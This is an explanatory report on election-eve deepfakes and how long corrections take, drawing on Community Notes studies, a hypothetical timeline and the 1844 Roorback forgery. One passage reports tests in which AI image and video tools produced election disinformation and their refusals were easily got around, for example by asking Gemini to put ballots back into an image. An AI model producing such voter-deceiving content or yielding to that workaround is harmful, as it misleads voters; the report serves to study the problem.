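# Election-eve synthetic media and the time gap between a lie and its correction

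## What is the gap between a lie and its correction, and why does it matter most before a vote?

Many false claims made during elections get an answer. The candidate denies them, a reporter checks them, or an election office publishes a notice. For most of a campaign, the delay before that answer does little harm because a voter who believed something false in the spring has months to hear otherwise. In the last hours before a vote, the answer may come too late for the voter to use it. That was true of printed smears and anonymous phone calls long before it was true of fabricated recordings.

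Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Examples include a cloned voice on a phone call and a video in which a candidate's lips move to a new script. A generated picture of an imaginary man stuffing a ballot box is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because it shows no real person. Both are made with generative AI, which Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* describes as software that takes a user's input, runs it through a pre-trained model and returns new text, images, audio or video.

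A correction is any public statement that a claim is false, whether from the person concerned, a fact-checker, a news outlet, an authority or other users of a platform. The correction lag is the time from the first posting of a false item to its first correction. The reach gap is the share of people who saw the false item but never saw its correction. A short lag does not guarantee a small reach gap, because a campaign can deny a video within ten minutes on an account that hardly any of the video's viewers follow.

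### Five stages

Before a correction does any good, someone has to notice the false item and verify that it is false. Then a candidate, a newsroom or an authority has to issue the correction. The platform has to label the post, limit its spread or take it down. Finally, the people who saw the lie have to see the correction.

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous account posts forty seconds of audio at 20:00 on the evening before a vote. In the recording, a candidate for mayor seems to promise a developer the site of the town's hospital. Polls open at 08:00 the next day.

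| Stage | What happens | Time taken | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A supporter hears the clip in a group chat and sends it to the campaign and a local reporter | 1 h 30 min | 21:30 |
| Verification | The reporter reaches the candidate, compares the clip with real recordings and finds an audio specialist who is still awake | 3 h | 00:30 |
| Issuing | An editor clears a short article | 45 min | 01:15 |
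| Platform action | A moderator reads the article and limits sharing of the clip | 3 h | 04:15 |
| Seeing the correction | People who heard the clip wake up, and some come across the article | open-ended | from about 06:30 |

The correction lag is five and a quarter hours, which would be reasonably fast for a local paper at night. If 200,000 people have heard the clip by the time the polls open and 30,000 of them have seen the article, the reach gap at 08:00 is 85 per cent.

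The stages run one after another, so shortening one saves only the time cut from that stage. A moderator who acted as soon as the article appeared would save three hours, but the town is asleep for all of them. Halving every stage would put the article out at about 22:40, when part of the audience is still awake. The candidate knows at once whether the words are genuine and can deny them at 21:31. But candidates also deny things they really said, so the reporter still needs the three hours of checking.

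It is hard to measure how long people take to notice a false claim. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) studies the WhatsApp numbers to which Indian users forward suspicious messages. It measures the time from the date a claim first reached a tipline to the date the fact-check was published, which leaves out any time the claim circulated before someone sent it in.

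A newsroom that rushes verification risks getting the story wrong. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) describes how a prominent Oregon news outlet announced in October 2026 that a deepfake of a Washington County candidate had gone viral across the country, only for the evidence that it was a deepfake to collapse. An editor who remembers that will want to make one more phone call before publishing.

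Platforms can act very quickly. In November 2026, Shen Po-yang's campaign for mayor of Taipei announced that Meta had taken down a clip with his cloned voice 73 minutes after the campaign reported it, according to 三立新聞網's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026). That figure comes from the campaign and leaves out the time before the report. Candidates who use the government's reporting portal file a police forensic finding with the complaint (林, *彰化地檢署揭選前慎防假訊息與AI深偽*, 2026), so noticing and verifying the clip had probably already taken some time. The evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation around elections in 2024, found that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube slowed down in late August and early September, that LinkedIn's delay was minimal, and that X's was exactly zero, which is hard to believe of any platform of that size.

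Corrections that depend on volunteers take much longer. A community note is a correction written by users, which X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours from the misleading post to the first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Election rumours may draw note-writers faster, but if those medians applied to the hospital clip, the first note would be written at 06:24 and the verdict would come at 13:36, well into polling day. In the study, 87.9 per cent of notes did not collect enough ratings for any verdict.

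There is little evidence on how many people who see a lie also see its correction within hours. Among the claims that fact-checkers took up from the Indian tiplines, no user had sent claims to more than one organisation, which suggests that each organisation has its own audience. A correction from one may never reach people who rely on another.

### Why the eve of a vote is different

Someone who believes a false rumour about a medicine can stop believing it next week and change pharmacist, but in most places a voter who stops believing a lie after casting a ballot can't change their vote. There are exceptions, such as Estonia, where people who vote online may change their vote during the voting period.

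A fake released in the evening is also harder to correct quickly. At 20:00, newsrooms have only their night staff, the election office has closed and the campaign's lawyer may have gone home. In countries with a silence period, when law or regulation restricts campaigning, election coverage or opinion polls, the rules may also prevent a denial from the candidate or broadcaster voters would most readily believe.

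Official remedies may also expire just before the vote. Taiwan's election law lets a candidate ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake and then request its removal in writing, which the platform must handle within two days. 林 notes that the procedure runs only until the day before the vote. If a candidate got through the police examination on the last evening, the platform's deadline would still fall after the polls had closed.

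False claims are also most common just before a vote. Ten days before Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026, police had taken up 251 cases of election falsehood, more than half of them since September, according to 三立新聞網's *選戰倒數10天！驚見「抹黑、作票傳言」滿天飛* (2026). The cases included smears of candidates, invented opinion polls and rumours of rigged counting. Part of the rise may be because people report more when an election is on their minds.

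A fake that appears on the final evening can't affect ballots already cast, so early and postal voting reduce the number of votes it can influence. But people vote on each day of early voting, so a lie released weeks before election day can also reach some of them just before they vote. Voters in Hamilton County, Ohio, were filling in ballots on 9 October for the election of 3 November 2026. On 28 October, an Associated Press report in MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026), described videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates. A correction that day came too late for anyone who had already watched one of the videos, believed it and voted. Postal voters can also be misled about their deadlines and signature rules.

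### Persuasive lies and procedural lies

A persuasive lie is about a candidate's words or conduct, such as a false claim that the candidate took a bribe or insulted pensioners at a private dinner. Procedural lies are about the vote itself, for example that a candidate has withdrawn, that polling day has moved, or that people can now vote by text message.

The difference between a procedural lie and a faked conversation matters most when a reporter tries to verify the claim. An election office knows the date of the vote and has the list of candidates, so the reporter can disprove a procedural lie with one call or a look at the office's website. But there is no complete record of what a candidate has said in private. To show that a conversation never took place, the reporter has to establish where people were, compare voices, or find the real recording that someone edited to make the clip.

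A lie about voting procedure can keep people from voting even if it circulates only briefly. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), automated calls on the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary told people that voting would take place a day later. The calls could work by keeping some voters at home until the polls closed, without having to change anyone's opinion of a candidate. A month earlier, official reminders would have overwhelmed the same message. A deepfake can also give such a lie the apparent authority of the election office. In *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, Howard showed California legislators an AI version of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, to illustrate how a foreign adversary could make an election official appear to give false voting instructions.

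Rumours of fraud do not quite fit either description, but an official can often answer them. A post on 3 November 2026 alleged that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, and users shared it nearly 10,000 times. The FBI told a reporter that it had carried out no election-related raid. The post's pictures showed a vehicle from the FBI's Atlanta office and ballots from San Francisco. A day later, another post alleged that a Texan who had died sixteen years earlier was still on the electoral roll. Fact-checkers searched the Harris County register and found a living man in his forties with the same name. Both cases appear in 央广网's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's digest of American fact-checks.

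Some legislators have drawn a similar line. A Canadian provision, in Justice Canada's *False statement of withdrawal of candidate* (2003), forbids knowingly publishing a false report that a candidate has withdrawn. In Australia it is a crime to publish material likely to mislead people about casting a vote, but the electoral authority has only limited powers over the truth of political advertising, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *FAQ* (2023). The elections blog The Poll Bludger traces this to a legal distinction between forming a voting judgment and recording it, and says voters are left to look after themselves when forming one. Britain's *Representation of the People Act 1983* went further by also covering some claims meant to persuade voters. It made it an offence to publish false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect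 the result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds for believing them.

### The Roorback forgery

On 21 August 1844 the Ithaca Chronicle, a newspaper in New York State, printed an extract from a travel book by a Baron Roorback. Neither the baron nor the book existed. The extract claimed that he had met a gang of slaves in Tennessee on their way to be sold, and that about forty of them had belonged to James K. Polk, the Democratic candidate for president, and had his initials branded on their shoulders. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Roorback Hoax*, a forger had adapted a passage from a genuine memoir by the geologist George Featherstonhaugh and added Polk and the brand. The rival Whig party admitted that its papers had been careless but denied inventing the story, and accused a local Democrat of planting it. Polk did own slaves, which made the lie more believable.

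The story stayed small for almost four weeks. On 16 September the Albany Evening Journal reprinted it, and Whig editors elsewhere took it up until Democrats traced the passage to its source and forced retractions, according to Jacksonian America's *Disinformation in the 1844 Presidential Campaign* (2024). On 7 October an antislavery paper in Michigan, the Signal of Liberty, told its readers in *Mr. Polk And His Slaves* that the article it had recently carried "was in part a forgery". The notice came 47 days after the Ithaca printing and some weeks before the election. Unlike corrections on social media, it went to the same subscribers who had received the forgery.

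The original Roorback was exposed as a lie before the vote, and Polk won by about 40,000 votes. His running mate thought the exposure would help him, but Jacksonian America concludes that nobody can say with certainty whether the affair made a difference. Merriam-Webster's *roorback* defines the word as a defamatory falsehood published for political effect and doesn't mention timing. By 1940, though, the Chicago Tribune was using it for a false report that appears in a campaign's final days, too late for the candidate to expose it before people vote.

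### What AI changes

Hung Tsung-yi, who ran a candidate's headquarters in Changhua County, Taiwan, said in September 2026 that smears used to come in letters pushed into mailboxes at midnight. *控AI深偽影片抹黑 陳素月競選團隊報案* (劉, 2026) reports that the campaign had just gone to the police over manipulated videos that attributed invented statements to its candidate and that someone had paid to run as advertisements. The intention was familiar, but AI had changed how much such a smear costs, how fast one person can make it and how real it looks.

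The standard example of fast, cheap synthetic media is a call that went out on the eve of New Hampshire's 2024 primary, in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged people to "save your vote" for November. The audio took less than 20 minutes to make and cost one dollar. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that the episode stood out in 2024 partly because nobody repeated it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that image generators of that period produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of tests. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reported that every tool the Brennan Center tested had made convincing false content, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and an invented raid on a registration drive. The two sets of tests differ too much to show a trend. Some of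 the 2026 refusals were also easy to get around. When asked to show someone tampering with postal ballots, the video company Runway's tool substituted ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini then put the ballots back on request.

In the same tests, most of the chatbots failed to recognise fabricated images, even ones they had generated themselves, so a night editor cannot rely on one to verify an image. Older forgeries often had a source that a checker could find. Polk's defenders could compare the baron's tale with Featherstonhaugh's memoir, and the Houston photographs came from identifiable places. A newly generated clip may have no original, so the checker has to look for evidence in the clip itself or in the candidate's diary.

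*Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people were concerned about AI-made fake content. Police figures from Taiwan help put that concern in proportion. After the 2026 vote, the interior ministry announced that officers had taken up 316 cases of election falsehood during the campaign and identified 21 deepfakes, 13 of them under election law (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*).

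## How much faster do false claims travel than their corrections?

The hospital clip and its timings are hypothetical. Researchers have been timing real false claims since the mid-2010s, nearly always on Twitter (now X), which for years let outsiders collect its posts in bulk. Their results range from six minutes to two weeks, depending on what they counted as a correction and when they stopped timing.

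### Early measurements on Twitter

The best-known figure, from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), is that the truth takes about six times as long as a falsehood to reach 1,500 people. They used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and searched Twitter for English-language replies that linked to the organisations' websites. They then traced the post each reply answered and everyone who had retweeted it. They called a post and its unbroken chain of retweets a cascade, so a rumour that ten people posted independently had ten cascades. The data covered 2006 to 2017 and included about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people.

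True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False political news reached more than 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other kinds of false news reached 10,000.

The people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and tweeted less, so better-connected users do not explain the difference. After allowing for such traits of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally. False rumours differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise, but the researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweets. Because they worried that fact-checkers might pick unusual stories, three students also investigated 13,240 cascades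 that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the pattern was nearly identical.

None of this measures how fast a correction travels. The true stories in the collection were rumours that turned out to be right, and they had no particular connection with the false ones. A fact-check saying "the candidate did not say this" is duller than a surprising true story, and may well travel even more slowly.

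Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalyzed the same Twitter data to see how much of the difference came from false cascades being bigger. A cascade of 50,000 people will nearly always have longer chains of retweets, and more people at each step, than a cascade of 500. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Differences remained when they ran the same test on videos, images, news and petitions, so the method does not remove them automatically. They concluded that true and false news spread in much the same way and differ mainly in infectiousness, meaning how readily one person's share leads to another's.

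A small difference in infectiousness can greatly change how far a post spreads. In the simplest model of a cascade, where each share leads on average to R further shares and R is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − R). A post with an R of 0.8 gets five shares on average, counting the first, and one with an R of 0.9 gets ten. The reanalysis is therefore consistent with falsehoods reaching larger audiences, but it undercuts the idea that they spread through a network in some special way. It also suggests that a correction people wanted to pass on could travel as far as the lie.

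The findings about long chains also call for caution because Twitter credited every retweet to the original poster, so researchers had to infer who had passed a story to whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), such inferences leave more room for error in larger cascades. The sixfold figure is more reliable because counting the people who retweeted a post does not require knowing who saw it from whom.

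Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Hoaxy*, came closer to timing corrections. From 14 October 2015 to 24 January 2016 they collected tweets that linked to any of 71 fake-news sites or six fact-checking sites. They then plotted the sharing of each group over time and shifted one curve against the other by up to 48 hours in either direction. The rises and falls lined up best when fact-checking ran about 13 hours behind, and they summarised the typical lag as 10 to 20 hours. If the hospital clip's correction followed that pattern, its sharing would trail the lie's by about an hour longer than the time between the posting and the opening of the polls.

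The 13-hour lag is based on total traffic, so it cannot separate the time a fact-check takes to appear from the time it takes to spread. A fact-check might appear after two hours and collect most of its shares ten hours later. Shao and colleagues also examined two individual cases, an Infowars story about American air strikes in Syria and a rumour that the actor Alan Rickman had not really died. The spikes for the false stories and the fact-checks lined up fairly well, but the chart used daily totals, which are too coarse to confirm a lag in hours. They also mention a much faster correction during Hurricane Sandy, when false reports that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded, which anyone in the building could check, were corrected in less than an hour.

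The 2017 French presidential campaign is more useful for directly comparing how widely lies and corrections spread. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* reports an average of 27.3 shares for each false story and 7.12 for each debunking, almost four to one. The dataset may have missed debunkings in newspapers other than Le Monde, which would make the corrections look weaker than they were. It also contains only 4,888 shares of false stories among 60 million tweets.

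False cascades also last longer, on average about 150 hours against 72 for true ones, according to *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*. Some sharing therefore continues after a correction that is half a day late. But a single late share can extend a cascade by days, and most people who see a post see it in the first hours.

### How a community note reaches the public

Much of the newer evidence comes from Community Notes, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. The programme began in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and opened to the rest of the world at the end of 2022. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) describe how the programme works.

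1. A contributor decides that a post is misleading and writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Contributors need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and they have to rate other people's notes for a while before they may write their own.
2. The note goes to other contributors with the status "needs more ratings". Ordinary users cannot see it yet.
3. Contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X will not consider displaying a note with fewer than five ratings.
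4. X's software rescores the note from time to time. If enough raters who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful, the note appears under the post.
5. The status can still change for two weeks after the note's creation, and then it locks.

X users who are not contributors can request a note on a post. In a pilot that began in June 2024, X showed contributors with a good record which posts less than 24 hours old had drawn many requests. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, found that these displays led those contributors to write notes sooner, although the pilot did not require anyone to rate the notes sooner.

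The fourth step is the slow one in political cases. X infers each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings rather than asking about their politics. Suppose a note explains that a damaging video of a Republican candidate is fake. Forty quick ratings from people who tend to rate alike might not be enough to display it, but a dozen from people who usually disagree might be. So the note stays hidden until some of the candidate's opponents read it and accept that it is right. The rule prevents one side from attaching notes to whatever it dislikes, but it also delays accurate ones.

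Contributors also choose what to rate, and about 20 per cent of raters supply 80 per cent of the ratings. Nudo and colleagues found that these very active raters were more polarised than the rest. When they reran X's code without some of these raters, a different set of notes appeared. Whether a note reaches the public can therefore depend on a few dozen people, who may not be online the night before an election. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), which analysed 1.76 million notes in 2025, found that 17 per cent of English-language notes had received no ratings by early that year.

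Under these rules, X often doesn't display accurate notes on election claims. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, reviewed the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 US elections. Its analysts judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had displayed only two, according to de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*. The posts without notes included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. A displayed note can also disappear. After an influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against a note on a false claim about Hurricane Milton, unhelpful ratings surged within an hour and the note was no longer displayed.

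### Why the measured lags run from hours to weeks

The published lags for community notes look contradictory, but they time different things.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Crowd* (health posts) | Post goes up | First note exists | Median 10.4 hours |
| *Beyond the Crowd* (health posts) | First note exists | Raters reach a verdict, helpful or not | Median 7.2 hours |
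| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post goes up | First helpful note | Median 15.3 hours, mean 65.7 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Note exists | Note becomes helpful | Median 6.2 hours, mean 21.7 hours |
| de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | Post goes up | Helpful note appears | Median 15.6 hours |
| DDIA | Contributor submits note | Note is published "in a definite way" | Mean 14 days |

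Estimates of the time from a post to a helpful note agree closely, at a little over 15 hours. De la Fuente and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a lag of 14.3 hours in data from December 2022 to 2023. They suggest that the lag may have grown since then, but the difference is small and the samples differ. A note that appeared 15.3 hours after the hospital clip would have reached the public at 11:18 on polling day, when some people had already voted.

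The mean delay is much longer than the median because a few notes appear on posts that are days or weeks old. If five notes took 3, 6, 15, 30 and 275 hours, the median would be 15 hours and the mean almost 66. For the night before a vote, the median is the better guide, and the quicker notes matter more than either. In the health data, the fastest quarter of posts had a first note within 3.4 hours, while the slowest tenth waited more than 49 hours. The health study's figure of 17.6 hours is the sum of its two medians. It is only an approximation because the posts that wait longest for a note are not necessarily the ones that wait longest for ratings.

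DDIA's 14-day average is an outlier, and it probably does not show how long readers waited for a note. X locks a note's status after exactly two weeks, so the average may well measure the time until the lock, long after many of the notes had first appeared. DDIA's figure for 2022, more than 100 days, fits that explanation. X introduced the lock in January 2023 and applied it to older notes as well, so a note from the previous summer would have locked only after several months. DDIA treats the 14 days as the time a note takes to go live and criticises X for it, but the medians measured from the same public data are hard to reconcile with that reading.

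These lags make the system look faster than it is, because a study can time only the notes that appeared, and most never do. The finding that 87.9 per cent of health notes never left "needs more ratings" has held up in later data. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13.1 per cent of 48,295 health notes had a verdict by October 2025. The counts in Razuvayevskaya and colleagues imply that about one in ten posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. Some of the others needed no correction, and contributors often write notes only to argue that a post does not need one. Still, the full set of posts has no median time to a displayed note, because more than half never displayed one.

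A smaller share of false posts gets a note when many false claims arrive at once. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, ISD examined 50 popular posts that made false or harmful claims and had more than 111 million views in total. Five of them (10 per cent) got a visible note, after a median delay of 46 hours. The 10 per cent figure is more reliable than the median, which is based on just those five posts. In a similar sample of false claims about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20 per cent got a note.

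In October 2024, shortly before the US election, X rebuilt its scoring system to publish notes faster, and it calls the results lightning notes. Social Media Today quotes the company's best case, a note that went live 14 minutes and 33 seconds after it was written and 18 minutes and 20 seconds after the post itself. Its author had therefore written it within four minutes of the post. The software can work that fast when raters are online and agree. After further criticism of the delays, X began testing another way of scoring notes in November 2025, but according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), its effect still needed analysis. AI can draft a note in under two minutes, but the draft still has to collect ratings.

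### Corrections in the replies

Other users dispute false posts on X far sooner than any Community Note appears. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts that had received notes. They looked for replies that challenged the post and gave a reason or evidence, such as "this photo is from 2019" rather than just "fake news!" They tested four language models against human judgements on a sample of replies, then used the best one to train a smaller model to sort all 2.2 million.

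The median time to the first fact-checking reply was six minutes, and 99.3 per cent of the posts had at least one within two hours. The median time to the first note was 9.7 hours, close to the figure for health posts. By then, the posts had an average of 70 fact-checking replies, although half had no more than about 15.

If replies count as corrections, false claims on X are corrected within minutes. Someone would probably have called the hospital clip a fake by 20:06, but that person might have been guessing. Zhang and colleagues counted any reply that tried to correct a post, whether or not the correction was right. In a comparison group of 100 posts for which nobody had written or requested a note, 79 per cent also drew a fact-checking reply within two hours. Posts with displayed notes attracted many more of these replies, so a sudden increase in them could be a useful warning for moderators.

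The six-minute figure may also be somewhat too low. In a test on 100 replies, the model labeled 18 as fact-checks where human readers found 15, so at least three were false alarms. The posts averaged about 1,200 replies each, and one early false alarm is enough to make the first correction seem faster than it was.

The evidence from replies that link to a fact-checking site is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found 1,734 of them, about half posted before the first note and half after. A user can say at once that something looks wrong, but can't link to a professional check until one has been published. The number of replies also doesn't measure how many people read them. Someone who scrolls past the hospital clip in a feed hears the candidate's voice and may never open the thread underneath.

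### Where nobody has timed the gap

Nearly all of these measurements come from Twitter or X. Meta copied the notes system for its American users in April 2025, and TikTok and YouTube have tried their own versions, but few platforms publish data as X does. X itself ended free bulk access to its posts in 2023, which makes it harder to match a note with the post it corrects. Pilarski and Pröllochs could not retrieve 17 per cent of the posts behind the notes they studied, because the posts had been deleted or restricted or the accounts suspended. People often delete a post once it gets a note, so some of the most successful corrections may be missing from the data.

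The lag is even harder to measure in private messaging, because outsiders can't see when a voice clip passed between family groups was first sent. Tiplines give a partial view. Research on India's 2019 election, cited by Pilarski and Pröllochs, found that users had already sent a tipline much of the misinformation that went viral in public WhatsApp groups. This is an encouraging sign that people notice misinformation quickly, but the research covers only groups that researchers could join.

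The method also fails on short video. Vosoughi's team could trace a retweet to the original post, but a clip that a viewer saves and uploads again has no such link. The copy's view count starts at zero, and a label on the first upload may not appear on the second. A researcher would have to match the sound or images of every copy to find out when the lie began and how many people had seen it.

None of the medians covers only the last evening before an election. Researchers could measure that evening separately, at least for X, because its public files record when each note was written and when its status changed. Poynter (2024) downloaded all 3,637 notes that contributors wrote on 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, for its own analysis.

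## What can a correction still achieve when it arrives hours late?

A community note that appears 15 hours after a false post can still slow the post's spread and change the minds of people who read the note. It does nothing for someone who saw the post at 21:00, went to bed and voted on the way to work. Researchers have measured how late notes affect sharing on X and tested in experiments what people believe after learning that a video is fake.

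### What a note does to sharing

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. They recorded each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes for three weeks. Notes eventually appeared on 6,757 of the posts. Comparing engagement before and after a note appeared would mislead, because engagement with nearly every post slows as it ages, with or without a note.

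For each noted post, the researchers built a comparison, called a synthetic control, from the 33,321 posts that never displayed a note. Suppose a video had 2,000 reposts and 300,000 views and was still spreading when its note appeared. They looked for un-noted posts with similar histories and weighted them so that their average matched the video's growth over the preceding hours (12 at most). They then used the average's later growth to estimate how the video would have spread without a note. As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and the method correctly found no effect in that hour.

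They measured the effect over the 48 hours after the note, by which time most posts have nearly stopped spreading.

| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Both columns measure the same loss, an average of 259 reposts per noted post. That is 46 per cent of the roughly 560 reposts a post would have gained after the note, but only 12 per cent of the 2,234 it would have had in all, because three-quarters of those came before the note.

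X had earlier run a randomised test in which people who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the post. The 46 per cent fall in reposts after a note is larger, probably because each person who decides not to repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from theirs. Consistent with this, posts travelled through shorter chains of reposts after a note than un-noted posts that grew by the same amount. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a note sways the original poster's followers less than strangers further down the chain, because followers may share the poster's outlook or feel some loyalty.

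In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimate that notes reduced later reposts by 62.0 per cent. They matched each noted post with an un-noted one whose author and content were similar, then compared how much sharing of each changed around the time of the note. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that sharing of the two posts would have declined in parallel if neither had displayed a note. Sharing of the paired posts did move together in the hours before the notes appeared.

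Much of the difference between 46 and 62 per cent comes from the dates the studies cover. Chuai and colleagues covered October 2022 to June 2024, and the effect in their data grew from about 25 per cent in the first two months to about 70 per cent at the end. Slaughter and colleagues point out that Chuai's estimates for March to June 2023 lie between 45.6 and 55.2 per cent, close to their own. Neither method can fully separate the effect of a note from the effect of other news. If a newspaper exposes a fake at about the time the note goes up, some of the fall in sharing is due to the newspaper's report.

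Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes prevented 15.3 per cent of reposts in the first 36 hours after a post appeared. When they simulated every note appearing two hours after its post, the figure rose to 53.1 per cent.

Notes also lead some users to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of deletion were about twice as high for posts whose notes scored just above X's threshold for display as for posts whose notes scored just below it. Deletion stops that copy of the lie from spreading, but it also removes the correction for anyone who comes back to look. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts had displayed notes with users whose proposed notes stayed hidden, and found no detectable fall in misleading posts afterwards.

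### A simple model of lateness

The half-life of a post is the time in which it collects half of all the views or shares it will ever get. In Chuai and colleagues' data it averaged 6.25 hours for posts that displayed notes, counting reposts in the first 36 hours. If sharing dies away at a steady rate, half of it is still to come after one half-life and a quarter after two. After a lag of *L* hours, with a half-life of *h* hours, the share still to come is 2^(−L/h). A correction that cuts later sharing by a fraction *r* therefore prevents this much of the total:

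r × 2^(−L/h)

With *h* = 6.25 and *r* = 0.46, the results are as follows.

| Correction lag | Sharing still to come | Sharing prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 37% |
| 5 h 15 min (the hospital clip) | 56% | 26% |
| 15 hours | 19% | 9% |
| 24 hours | 7% | 3% |

Saving an hour matters much more when the lag is short. Cutting the lag from two hours to one prevents another 4 per cent of the total, while cutting it from 15 hours to 14 prevents only 1 per cent more. Even with the larger estimate of 0.62 for *r*, a note that arrives after 15 hours prevents just 12 per cent, so the strength of a very late note's effect hardly matters.

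The model assumes that sharing decays at a steady rate, but real posts keep being shared for longer than this predicts. Dividing the second column of Slaughter and colleagues' results by the first gives the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared. They also broke down the results by the post's age at that point, which can then be compared with the model.

| Age of post when note appeared | Cut in later reposts | Reposts still to come, measured | Reposts still to come, model |
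|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 26–90% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 8–26% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 0.5–8% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | about 2% | under 0.5% |

In every group of posts noted after 12 hours, more sharing remained than the model predicts. This may be partly because contributors are more likely to notice and rate notes on old posts that are still circulating. The half-life is also too short because it leaves out reposts made after 36 hours. Notes that appeared between 12 and 23 hours after posting prevented 12.3 per cent of all reposts, so the model's estimate of 9 per cent for a 15-hour lag is somewhat too low.

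The table also shows that *r* isn't constant, because later notes reduce the remaining sharing by less. Chuai and colleagues likewise found a 68 per cent cut for notes displayed four to eight hours after the post, but 46 per cent for those displayed after 20 to 24 hours. Treating *r* as constant therefore means the model overestimates the effect of late notes, which is the opposite of the error caused by the long tail.

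The model's weakest assumption is that views fall as much as reposts do. After a note, reposts fell by 46.1 per cent but views by only 13.5 per cent, because a post still reaches its author's followers, and people who decline to share it have still seen it. If 0.135 replaces 0.46 in the model, a note prevents 11 per cent of views when it arrives after two hours and less than 3 per cent after 15 hours. The second figure is too low, because views arrive later than reposts do. About 41 per cent of views were still to come when the average note appeared, against 25 per cent of reposts, and notes prevented 5.5 per cent of all views. Still, voters are affected by what they see, and late notes prevent very few views.

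The outlook is better for the remaining viewers, who see the correction directly beneath the lie. The main benefit of a note added after 15 hours may be that roughly the last 40 per cent of views include an explanation.

Notes may even attract an audience to very old posts. When a note appeared more than 47 hours after the post, views grew 13.6 per cent faster than they would have without it and replies 27 per cent faster, although likes and reposts still fell. Posts that had few reposts before their notes often gained a little too. A campaign that finds a fake with 300 views on the eve of a vote has some reason to report it quietly to the platform and keep a denial ready, rather than publicize it.

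### The clock on the night before a vote

The model includes all the sharing a post will ever get, but only sharing before someone votes can affect their vote. Someone who votes when polls open at 08:00 has had twelve hours to hear the hospital clip, and about 74 per cent of the sharing is over by then. A correction shown as a note under the clip at 01:15 would have prevented 26 per cent of all sharing, but only 14 percentage points of that reduction would have come before 08:00.

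Half-lives are averages over posts published at all times of day, but the audience for a clip posted at 20:00 soon goes to sleep. More of its sharing will happen at breakfast than the model predicts, so a correction in place by 06:30 could work better than these figures suggest, at least for people who vote after work. Neither study measured posts from the eve of a vote separately.

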